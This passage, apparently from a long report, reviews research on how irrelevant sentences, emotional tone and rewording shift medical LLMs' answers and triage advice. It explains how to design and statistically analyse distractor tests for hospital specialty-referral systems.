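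The researchers used templates to vary the topic of the added sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers, which produced 58,052 altered problems. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the answers, then tested models on a sample of 4,000.

When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. A stricter score counts an original problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version of it. Codex scored 6% on this measure, so it failed at least one version of nearly every problem even though it solved most of the altered problems overall.

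Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy more when they were on the same topic as the problem. Codex solved 63.1% of problems with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones. If the same holds in medicine, a remark about a relative's illness should mislead a model more than a remark about the weather. Codex is long obsolete, but later medical studies used the same design.

### Choosing cases with an agreed answer

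In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MedDistractQA from MedQA, a bank of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several options, with one marked correct in the answer key.

Exam questions leave out almost everything that doesn't matter, which is a weakness when they are used for this kind of test. In real medical conversations, less than 20% of the words are medically significant, according to research cited in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model that has learned to treat every sentence of an exam question as a clue may be misled by an irrelevant sentence that it would ignore in a patient's message.

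Cai and colleagues used 512 MedQA cases that call for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the disease themselves. This is closer to practice, but it requires judging whether an answer such as "atheroembolic renal disease" matches the reference answer. They used another LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge and also gave it the case description. If that description included the added sentences, they could have distracted the judge too.

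Specialty referral avoids this problem because the model chooses from a fixed list of departments. However, the task has no official answer key, so Liu and colleagues relied on cases where two physicians agreed. They also had GPT-4o make the language more consistent before the physicians' review. A tester interested in distractors should skip that step, since it can remove the untidiness being tested.

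### Writing the distractors

For MedDistractQA, GPT-4o took a medical term from one of the wrong options and wrote a sentence around it. The sentence either used the term figuratively or applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet. One example is "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer", and in another, an aunt's fish has a heart attack. The researchers call these sentences comically irrelevant. Few patients write like this, but each sentence suggests a particular wrong answer, so a tester can see whether the model moved towards it.

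To get distractors with no medical content, Cai and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write ten everyday sentences per case about the patient's hobbies, home or background. They call these sentences red herrings. In one case, a man has kidney failure two weeks after doctors threaded a tube into his heart and placed a stent. The added sentences mention documentaries, a fishing boat, the tax season and a new kitchen with granite countertops.

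These sentences are more like real asides, but they suggest no particular wrong answer, so the test can count errors but can't show which answer a distractor led the model toward. Even dull details can have medical associations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reasoned that granite contains silica, that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma, and that the patient's countertops had therefore triggered a scleroderma crisis in his kidneys. Silica dust is a risk for people who cut stone for a living, but this man had only chosen his countertops. The true cause was cholesterol that the heart procedure had knocked loose.

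A tester can also search for the most damaging sentence. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *EXCISE* to make MedQA-TD, a harder version of the exam test. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote eight candidate distractors for every wrong option and discarded any that pointed to the correct option. It then answered the question with each remaining candidate added, and the researchers kept the one that pushed it furthest towards a wrong answer.

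The choice of sentence had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.7% on the original questions, 54.5% with the MedDistractQA sentences and 40.7% with the selected ones. All nine models lost between 19 and 32 points on each type of selected distractor, even though none of them had been used to select the distractors. A safety report should separate figures like these, which measure how badly a model can fail on awkward sentences, from figures on how often it fails on ordinary ones.

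### Confirming that the answer stands

If an added sentence changes the right answer, a model that changes its answer has done nothing wrong. Studies must therefore check that the sentences they add are irrelevant, and they have not done this thoroughly enough. Vishwanath and colleagues relied on their instructions to GPT-4o and describe no check by clinicians.

Cai and colleagues had one experienced clinician review 51 of their 512 cases, and the clinician judged every red herring in them irrelevant. That is reassuring, but a sample this small could show no faults even if almost 6% of all the cases, or about 30, had them. The clinician also saw the true diagnosis beforehand, which makes it easier to dismiss a detail that might have seemed worth asking about before the diagnosis was known.

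Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently judged 100 MedQA-TD questions. Neither thought any distractor changed the answer. When asked whether a clinician might use the added sentence as evidence, one student answered "possibly" for one question and the other did so for four.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with misleading medical claims. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 of its items and judged that the original answer still held in 84.3% of them. False medical claims are more likely than irrelevant details to change the right answer, so adding irrelevant sentences probably leaves the original answer correct more often. Even so, if about one in six items might have a new right answer, it is impossible to tell whether a small fall in accuracy comes from the model's mistakes or from those changed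 answers.

In a more demanding check, clinicians choose the department themselves. One group sees the original description and another sees the version with the distractor, and neither knows what the tester changed. If the two groups choose differently, the tester drops the pair. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice, similarly reports clinicians' accuracy next to that of five LLMs across several changes to the cases, which shows whether the same changes affect both people and models.

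### Inserting the sentences

An added sentence gives a description new content and also makes it longer. Cai and colleagues separated these effects on two of their models by inserting one, five or ten irrelevant sentences at random sentence breaks, then all ten in a single block, and then blank space of the same length.

| What the researchers added | Llama 3.1 8B, % correct | Mistral 8x7B, % correct |
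|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| One sentence | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Five sentences, scattered | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| Ten sentences, scattered | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| Ten sentences in one block | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Blank space | 39.0 | 39.9 |

Adding blank space made almost no difference, so Cai and colleagues attribute the damage to the meaning of the added sentences. The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks because many models convert a long run of spaces into only a few units before processing it. A gap as long as ten sentences on the page may therefore be much shorter for the model. A dull sentence of the same length would be a better control.

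Adding five irrelevant sentences harmed Llama's performance as much as adding ten. Scattering the sentences did more harm than keeping them together, perhaps because it separates related clinical facts. Patients also scatter irrelevant details, so a test that always puts them in one block may underestimate the problem.

The position of a single distractor also matters. Hong and colleagues found that all nine models they tested did worst when the distractor came at the end of the case, where MedQA-TD normally puts it. A tester should either randomize the position or report results for each position.

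### Running each version more than once

An LLM can give different answers to the same text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Vishwanath and colleagues set it to zero for every model that allowed it. That removes most of the randomness, but a service that runs at a higher temperature will behave less predictably than the models did in the test.

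Cai and colleagues ran every version three times at the settings the models' developers recommended. Liu and colleagues ran their referral test five times and found that scores varied much more between runs for some models than for others. With plain instructions, the 95% confidence interval was 0.5 points either side of the average for GPT-5 and 4.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A distractor that lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by three points could easily go unnoticed in a single run.

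Running the unaltered description twice is the simplest way to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the added sentences. If 2% of right answers turn wrong on the second run, then 2 percentage points of any drop in accuracy seen after adding irrelevant sentences are probably noise.

A model that answers repeated or reworded questions consistently can still change its answer when irrelevant details are added. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) tested versions of Gemini and ChatGPT on 52 scenarios and on rewordings with the same meaning. Neither model ever changed its diagnosis. When the researchers added irrelevant but plausible details, Gemini changed its diagnosis in 40% of the altered scenarios and ChatGPT in 30%.

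### Comparing the pairs

In a hypothetical test, a model reads 500 patient descriptions, each with and without an added irrelevant sentence. It chooses the right specialty for 400 of the original descriptions. With the added sentence, 40 of those answers become wrong, and 15 answers that had been wrong become right.

| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
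| **Wrong without it** | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| **Total** | 375 | 125 | 500 |

Adding the irrelevant sentences lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, but it changes whether the model's answer is correct in 55 of the 500 cases, or 11%. In 40 cases a right answer becomes wrong, and in 15 a wrong answer becomes right. The net change in accuracy therefore understates the harm. If 40 wrong answers had become right instead of 15, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, although 40 patients would still have lost a correct referral.

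An irrelevant sentence can sometimes lead a model to the right answer, either because the model was undecided and any change would have altered its choice, or because the sentence happens to suggest the right department. For example, a model about to send a heart patient with an aching arm to orthopaedics could switch to cardiology only because the description mentions the father's heart.

MedMisBench includes a case where average accuracy hid changes in individual answers. In one condition, Zhou and colleagues gave models a true statement supporting the right option and a misleading statement for every wrong one. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The average barely changed because the true statements corrected about as many other answers.

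McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the cases that changed. With *b* for the number that turned wrong and *c* for the number that turned right, the statistic is

**(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4**

If distractors made no difference to accuracy, a change from wrong to right would be as likely as a change from right to wrong, so *b* and *c* would be about equal. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty, and 11.4 less than one time in a thousand. The formula leaves out the 360 cases that were right both times and the 85 that were wrong both times, because adding distractors didn't change whether those answers were correct.

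Pairing the two versions of each case makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester compared 80% with 75% as if they came from separate groups of 500 cases, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and many researchers would call the result inconclusive. Cai and colleagues used an unpaired test, Fisher's exact test. Their published probabilities are also consistent with counting three runs of the same case as three independent cases, which exaggerates the evidence. These two choices have opposite effects, so a better analysis could strengthen or weaken their borderline results.

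Vishwanath and colleagues did take pairing into account. Their formula for the standard error of the change uses the accuracy without distractors, *p₁*, the accuracy with them, *p₂*, and the share of questions answered correctly both times, *p₁₂*. For *n* pairs it is

**√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)) / n ]**

In the invented example, *p₁* is 0.80, *p₂* is 0.75 and *p₁₂* is 0.72, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The loss is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8.

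### The pull rate

The pull rate is the share of paired cases in which a correct answer changes to the specialty that the distractor suggests. Neither the accuracy drop nor McNemar's statistic measures this. If 30 of the 40 correct answers that became wrong changed to that specialty, the pull rate is 30 out of 500, or 6%. The other ten changed to different answers, which suggests that the distractor disrupted the model's triage in those cases without directing it to a particular specialty.

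Studies use different denominators for similar measures. Zhou and colleagues divide by the number of originally correct answers, and by that measure the same 30 cases would be 7.5%. When they added one misleading claim to each question, models changed 51.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Nearly nine in ten of those changes were to the option that the claim supported (45.4% of the originally correct answers).

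A model would choose the suggested specialty in some cases even without a distractor. Hong and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B picked the wrong option that a figurative distractor was meant to promote in 17.4% of the original questions and in 45.8% once the distractor was added. Reporting only the second figure would overstate the effect. The pull rate avoids most of this problem because it includes only cases the model first answered correctly, but an inconsistent model can still switch to the suggested specialty by chance. Replacing the distractor with a neutral sentence shows how often that happens. If the neutral sentence produces the same change in 4 of the 500 cases, subtracting those leaves about 5% as the distractors' own effect.

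### How much accuracy the models lost

Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models. Figurative distractors lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points, depending on the model, and remarks about bystanders lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9 points. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lost far more accuracy than proprietary ones.

| Group | Models | Average loss, figurative | Average loss, bystander |
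|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Open, medically trained | 3 | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |

Models that scored higher on the original questions also lost less accuracy when irrelevant sentences were added, and differences in original score accounted for about half of the variation in losses. The proprietary models mostly had higher original scores, so their smaller losses may not be due to being proprietary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both strong reasoning models of early 2025, were among the most robust.

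Hong and colleagues offer evidence on why stronger models are less affected by distractors. They took questions that two small models had answered correctly and measured how strongly each model favored the right option over the one the distractor would promote. The distractor changed the answer to the promoted option in 57% to 78% of cases where that preference was weakest, and in 10% to 25% where it was strongest. A model with more medical knowledge has fewer close calls, so a distractor can change fewer of its answers. The invented classifier that gave dermatology a probability of 0.57 for the chest rash was vulnerable because its choice was a close call.

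Losses also depended on the kind of question. They averaged 10.1 points for questions about diagnosis and 11.0 for those about the respiratory system, while scores rose slightly on legal and ethical questions. Choosing a specialty is more like diagnosis than medical law, so the diagnosis results are probably more relevant to it.

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025), by several of the same researchers, repeated the figurative test on harder material. It tested 28 models on 2,904 text-only questions that trainee neurosurgeons use to practise for their board exams. General-purpose open models lost 5.6 to 20.4 points, and proprietary models lost 1.4 to 6.7. Of the six models that passed on the original questions, one failed when the distractors were added. The repeated result makes the pattern more credible, though both studies used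 the same style of machine-written sentence.

Everyday irrelevant details reduced accuracy less in stronger models. Cai and colleagues found the largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 9.4 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of its correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 80.9% to 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 72.6% to 70.5%, but neither drop was statistically significant. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost 6.5 points, while the 27-billion-parameter version lost only 2.4.

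### Distractors as exam hints

Some of these losses may come from the exam format. One MedDistractQA question describes a boy with painful urination and red urine, and asks what kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, after noting that this virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections. Its response described the joke as a hint and "a direct clue".

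This reasoning makes some sense in an exam, because question writers add jokes for a reason and this joke repeats the wording of an option almost exactly. But a patient writing to a hospital isn't setting a puzzle and has no answer options to echo.

As a control, Hong and colleagues added sentences that pointed to the correct option and tested four models. Average accuracy rose from about 65% on the original questions to 78.5%, compared with 40.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option. The models were treating the sentence as a clue whether it pointed to the correct option or a wrong one. If the extra text had only confused them, the helpful sentences would not have raised their scores so much.

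The free-answer test by Cai and colleagues removes the options and the medical vocabulary, and the losses for the strongest models nearly disappear. This is consistent with exam hints inflating the measured losses. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of distractor, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the loss comes from hints.

A referral system may have a weaker form of the same problem. Its instructions usually include a list of departments, so a patient's mention of a heart operation shares wording with "cardiology" or "heart surgery" on the list. A tester can present the same cases with and without the list, then have clinicians match the answers given without it to departments. If the pull rate is much higher with the list, the shared wording is part of the cause.

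### Three remedies that did little

Vishwanath and colleagues also tried three remedies that developers often suggest. The first, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, made no significant difference to accuracy on the figurative distractors (p = 0.341, meaning that a difference at least as large would often arise by chance). Hong and colleagues got the same result on their harder questions, where the instruction changed the accuracy of three models by half a point or less.

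An instruction to ignore irrelevant details had worked in arithmetic, where it raised Codex's score from 72.4% to 77.8%. The difference may be in what the model has to recognise. Hong and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in which the distractor is an aunt's remark about her parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers. The model's response described the parrot as a red herring, but then used it as a clue and gave the answer "teardrop cells". The instruction can't help much if a model correctly identifies a detail as irrelevant and uses it anyway.

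The second was retrieval, in which software looks up a relevant passage and gives it to the model with the question. The researchers added the best-matching paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, to the original MedQA questions. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by as much as 10.3 points or rose by as much as 1.9. Models that lost more accuracy with the textbook paragraph also tended to lose more with distractors, though the link was weak. A retrieved passage can therefore act as a distractor. The researchers did not test retrieval on questions that contained distractors, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help a model ignore a patient's asides.

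The third was additional training on medical text, which made no significant difference overall. Of two medical models built on Llama 3 8B, Meerkat was significantly more robust than the original, while UltraMedical appeared slightly less robust. The study included only three medical models, so their average is weak evidence about medical training in general. A hospital should therefore test the specific model it is considering rather than assume that medical training has made it more robust.

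### Results for newer models

Distractor tests lag behind the models in use. Even MedQA-TD, from October 2026, covers only open models released in 2024 and 2025. No one seems to have published results from adding plainly irrelevant sentences to prompts for models released in 2026.

In MedMisBench, a single misleading claim made GPT-5.4 abandon 36.1% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon 39.9%, both at medium reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65.0% at high effort. Gemini also had the highest score of any model on the original questions, at 83.5%, so the rule that stronger models resist misleading claims better did not hold here.

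Most of these claims were false medical statements, such as an invented threshold or an exception to a treatment rule. A model could be prone to believing false rules but not to following irrelevant details. The closest category in the benchmark is "spurious anchoring", where the added sentence draws attention to a striking but irrelevant feature. These sentences overturned 20.9% of correct answers on average, compared with 64.1% for invented exceptions. However, they still gave a reason to choose a wrong option, unlike a patient's remark about a relative.

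Another study, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), suggests that recent models cope well with material that is merely irrelevant. The researchers gave models a chest X-ray to interpret along with up to five old reports about other parts of the body or unrelated findings. GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while the scores of general open models fell more. The researchers also counted individual predictions that changed from right to wrong, and they warn that unrelated history still shifted decisions in every model family. Because the task involves images and formal reports, it provides only indirect evidence about patients' messages.

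The best models of late 2026 probably lose little accuracy when the description of a straightforward case includes ordinary irrelevant remarks, but nobody has measured how often such remarks sway their choice of specialty when referring patients. Smaller models, which hospitals may prefer because they can run them on their own computers, are likely to do worse.

### Adapting the test to specialty referral

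To test location words, a tester should change the location and as little else as possible. Replacing one body part with another is better than adding a sentence, because the message keeps the same length and structure. If the test needs an extra sentence, a matching sentence without the body part can be the control. The table shows how this might work for a patient with a rash.

| Version | Patient's words | Right department |
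|---|---|---|
| Original | "An itchy rash has come up on my back." | Dermatology |
| Changed location | "An itchy rash has come up on my chest." | Dermatology |
| Location in passing | "An itchy rash has come up on my back. I was washing my son's knee when I noticed it." | Dermatology |
| Neutral sentence | "An itchy rash has come up on my back. I was washing my son's shirt when I noticed it." | Dermatology |

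If the model answers "orthopaedics" for the knee and "dermatology" for the shirt, the word "knee" has probably caused the error. Before running the test, clinicians should record which specialty each location suggests. Otherwise a tester may decide afterwards that the distractor pointed to whichever specialty the model chose.

These pairs have a weakness of their own: a program that deleted every body part would pass them all. The test therefore needs control cases in which the location should change the answer:

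| Patient's words | Right department |
|---|---|
| "My left eye has been red and sore for three days." | Ophthalmology |
| "My big toe has been red and sore for three days." | Rheumatology |

The model passes a control only if it gets both versions right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList, which includes both kinds of case. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same, and in a directional expectation test, it should change in a known way. In a trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults in a language program as people who did not.

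*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that an invariance test can be run without knowing whether either output is correct, because it only compares the two with each other. A hospital could take thousands of real messages with no agreed department, add a harmless remark to each and count how often the recommendation changes. Clinicians would need to examine only the messages where it did. This makes it easy to search for problems, but it can't give a pull rate, which counts only answers that were right to begin with.

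The test cases should include difficult ones. A rash is easy to refer, and a model that strongly favors dermatology will probably still choose it after an irrelevant sentence is added. With vague complaints, such as tiredness or dizziness, an irrelevant location is more likely to determine the referral. Clinicians also disagree on these cases, so a tester who discards every case with disagreement will lose many of the most informative ones. One solution is to accept any department on an agreed list, as Song and colleagues did for rare diseases, and to count a pull only when the model chooses a department that isn't on the list.

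The correct department for each case, including the sore toe, also depends on the hospital's list of departments. Liu and colleagues had physicians label the same 860 medical records for two hospitals, one with 45 departments on its list and the other with 25. A tester who labels cases for two hospitals in this way can check whether a distractor causes errors with a long list that has many similar departments but not with a shorter one.

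For the main result, each case should appear in only one pair, because McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. A model tends to get different versions of the same case all right or all wrong, so adding ten distractors to each of 50 cases does not produce 500 independent pairs. Extra versions are still useful for the stricter score from the arithmetic test, which is the share of cases that the model gets right with every distractor.

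The results should show which specialties the model confused, as well as the total number of errors. Sending thirty cardiology patients to orthopaedics is worse than making thirty errors spread over twenty departments, because patients with heart trouble end up waiting for the wrong doctor. The tester should record the urgency the model assigns separately from the specialty. Rewriting the same facts in a frightened tone needs a separate test, since it adds no new detail.

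If none of 500 pairs shows a pull, the true pull rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The measured rate applies only to messages that contain a distractor, because every case in the test had one. If that rate is 6% and one real message in five mentions a misleading body part, about 1.2% of all patients would be sent to the wrong place. To make this conversion, a hospital has to read a sample of its own patients' messages and count how many contain a distractor.

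## How tone, wording and other people's opinions change the advice

A patient's tone can change a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. "I have a rash on my arms" and "Oh no, I have a rash on my arms!!" describe the same problem, but the frightened version can lead to different advice. Unlike the sentences added in MedDistractQA, it doesn't mention an unrelated organ or disease. A relative's opinion that the patient is making a fuss can also change the advice.

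Almost all the evidence concerns urgency, and it says little about whether tone changes the department a model chooses.

### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote about 200 messages in nine ways. Some were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask clinicians health questions, and the rest came from invented cancer patients. The researchers first removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. A small model, Llama 3 8B, then swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the message sound unsure or colourful. The other five changes used simple text rules, such as turning every full stop into an exclamation mark. One colourful rewrite added "Oh god" to the start of a cancer patient's plain report of a rash.

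Four models answered every version: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters. All four are old by December 2026 standards. They replied in free text, and Llama 3 8B extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions from the replies: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should visit a clinician, and whether the patient needs a resource, such as a test or a specialist referral.

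The models ran at a moderate temperature, so their answers could change even when the text didn't. To account for this, the researchers also ran the originals repeatedly and subtracted the rate at which those answers changed. The table shows the remaining change for the question about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Rewrite | Extra changes in the advice | Extra patients wrongly switched to self-care |
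|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Self-management advice changed by 7.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the question about visits and 3.2 for the one about resources. Colourful language changed the most advice and led to the most patients being wrongly sent home, but otherwise the two effects didn't match well. Uncertain language changed a lot of advice but led to few patients being wrongly sent home, while typing everything in lower case changed less advice and led to twice as many being wrongly sent home.

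Colourful rewrites were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so length may explain part of their effect. The researchers had clinicians' answers to check against for only 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the forum posts.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that advice changes, and they caution against expecting any particular change to recur. They also found that, under most rewrites, models were more likely to wrongly stop recommending a visit for women than for men.

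In a separate experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style cases altered using seven of the rewrites, and their accuracy fell by about 7 points. The loss was almost the same when the models read the full written case (7.5 points) as after a conversation of several turns (7.6 points), although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation. The loss is more likely due to the harder task of naming a disease than to the conversation.

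### The same messages in front of physicians

The 2026 benchmark *Sense and Sensitivity*, by three of the same researchers and two others, tested rewritten messages on doctors as well as models. It has 6,232 scenarios, each a version of one of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each of those, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the physicians' majority answer to the original version of a case as correct.

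GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, MedGemma 27B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered the same three questions. This time GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, which were of four kinds: gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colourful. The colourful tone was much milder than before, because GPT-4o could add only one or two words like "really" or "very" to a sentence and could not add capitals. In the researchers' example, arms that "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze became arms that "really sometimes hurt".

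On the original scenarios, GPT-4o averaged 91.7% across the three questions, slightly more than the 90.5% for individual physicians. Colourful tone cost it 10.1 points. It would be a mistake to subtract that from 91.7%, because the higher figure includes exam-style cases whose tone the researchers left alone. The fairer comparison is within the two collections that did get a new tone:

| Version | Physicians, forum posts | GPT-4o, forum posts | Physicians, cancer messages | GPT-4o, cancer messages |
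|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Gender swapped | 83.7% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Gender removed | 83.5% | 82.8% | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| Uncertain | 85.2% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Colourful | 83.1% | 79.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% |

Adding a few intensifiers had a large effect. GPT-4o lost about ten points in both collections, while Qwen2.5 lost 14.4 points on the forum posts and 19.6 on the cancer messages.

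### Whether tone sways physicians too

The physicians also lost about 5 points under colourful tone, which makes them look about half as distractible as GPT-4o. Much of that loss probably comes from the scoring, because a physician's answer counted towards the majority that defined the right answer only if they had read the original message rather than a rewritten one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three physicians each give the best answer 90% of the time, independently of one another. All three agree in 73% of cases. In the other 27%, two of the three are in the majority. The average physician therefore matches the majority this often:

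**0.73 + 0.27 × 2/3 = 0.91**

Now a fourth physician, exactly as good, reads a rewritten version that changes nothing. The majority of the first three gave the best answer in 97.2% of cases, so the fourth matches it this often:

**0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1 = 0.88**

The score falls by 3 points even though the rewrite had no effect. Models' answers are never counted in the vote that decides the right answer, so their scores don't fall for this reason.

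The gender rewrites fit this explanation. On the forum posts, physicians lost 4.4 and 4.6 points with these rewrites, nearly as much as the 5.0 they lost with colourful tone, even though the researchers had removed the cases in which gender mattered. GPT-4o lost clearly more with colourful tone (10.1 points) than with either gender rewrite (5.4 and 7.1). Physicians may well react to a patient's tone, but these figures don't show that they do.

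Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede studied the question more directly by comparing ChatGPT with residents (doctors in specialist training) on cases with clinical distractors or disruptive patients. Another team later cited this work for an average fall of 21% in diagnostic accuracy, in the peer-review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). That team used the figure as evidence about LLMs, so it should not be used to estimate how much accuracy doctors lose.

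### Whether the rewrite changes the case

One objection to all these experiments is that a change in wording may also change the clinical meaning. Pain that "really" hurts may be worse pain, in which case a model is right to respond to the word. Some rewrites do change the meaning. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 60 clinical cases in a patient's voice without adding or removing any fact. A physician reviewed the rewrites and rejected eight. Four of those had softened the signs of urgency, and one had turned the patient into a relative describing somebody else.

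*Sense and Sensitivity* addresses the objection that the rewrites may have changed the medical facts. It repeats the analysis using only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer to the original and the rewritten version. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. If a rewrite had changed the facts enough to matter for the decision, the physicians should have changed their answer and the case should have been removed.

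| Who answered | Average change in accuracy on the remaining cases |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 points |

So the models still lost accuracy, though most lost less than in the headline figures. The table averages the gender and tone rewrites together, which hides some larger effects. On the remaining cases, uncertain language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6% on whether a patient should come in. MedGemma's accuracy changed little, but it averaged only 74.2% on the original scenarios, where a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored about 85%.

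The researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority answer had not changed. The physicians' figure of 0.8 points was therefore almost certain to be small, and it is not evidence that physicians are consistent.

Restricting answers to yes or no leaves some doubt about the models too. "Yes, come in" covers a visit tonight and a visit next month, so a rewrite could make a case more urgent without changing any physician's answer. The physicians' majority answer can also stay the same when their vote shifts from three to nothing to two to one. The researchers accept that an unchanged yes or no does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. I think the possibility of a clinical difference is a fairly weak defence of the models, because they answered the same coarse questions as the physicians.

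A bigger gap is that nobody tested a rewrite in a neutral tone. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from emotion and how much from any change of wording. For DeepSeek-R1, most of it may come from the change of wording, since its average loss across all the cases was 15.0 points from gender rewrites and 15.4 from tone rewrites.

### Less care or more care

The 2025 researchers warned that rewrites reduce the care that models recommend, while the 2026 researchers warned about unnecessary care. Two cases from *Sense and Sensitivity* show that the same kind of rewrite can have either effect.

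A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. In the uncertain version, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests in both versions. Four of the five models recommended both a visit and tests for the original message, but neither for the uncertain one.

Another person had stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version of the message. All five models gave the same answer for the original version, but recommended tests or other resources when the message said that lunch was "possibly" spicy.

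The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the direction:

| | Gourabathina and colleagues | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and 8B, Palmyra-Med | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5, MedGemma, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Cases | Forum posts and cancer messages | The same two sources, plus exam-style and other clinical cases |
| Form of the answer | Free text, from which a small model extracted yes or no | Yes or no |
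| Correct answer | Clinicians' answers, for 60% to 80% of messages | Majority of three physicians |
| Main measure of harm | Switches from more care to less | Care that physicians thought unnecessary, and needed care that models missed |

The last row probably matters most. The 2025 measures count patients who lost a recommendation for care, but not those who gained one. The 2026 measure of unnecessary care covers both the original and rewritten messages, and most of the models recommended more of it than the physicians did even on the originals. A model can send too many healthy people to the clinic and still tell a sick person to stay at home because the message sounded unsure. The unchanged accuracy in the 2025 experiment is consistent with this, since some changes must have corrected earlier mistakes.

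The choice of models may also play a part, but no model appears in both experiments, so there is no way to check. A hospital that tests its own system should count changes in each direction separately.

### Anxious patients in referral notes

Tone can also reach a model indirectly, when a doctor's note describes the patient as anxious. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues tested this on 30 physician-written cases in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing* (*Rheumatology*, 2026). They reworded each case three times and gave the reworded cases to five LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They then made 57 changes to the patient's background, the clinical context or the note's framing, without changing the underlying clinical information. The experiment took more than 200,000 queries.

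The models initially agreed well with specialists, scoring 0.869 on a combined measure of 16 clinical fields. When the note described the patient as anxious, they gave a psychological cause for the symptoms in 13.1% of answers, up from 4.5%. The odds of a psychological explanation were 3.2 times as high for an anxious patient as for a stoical one.

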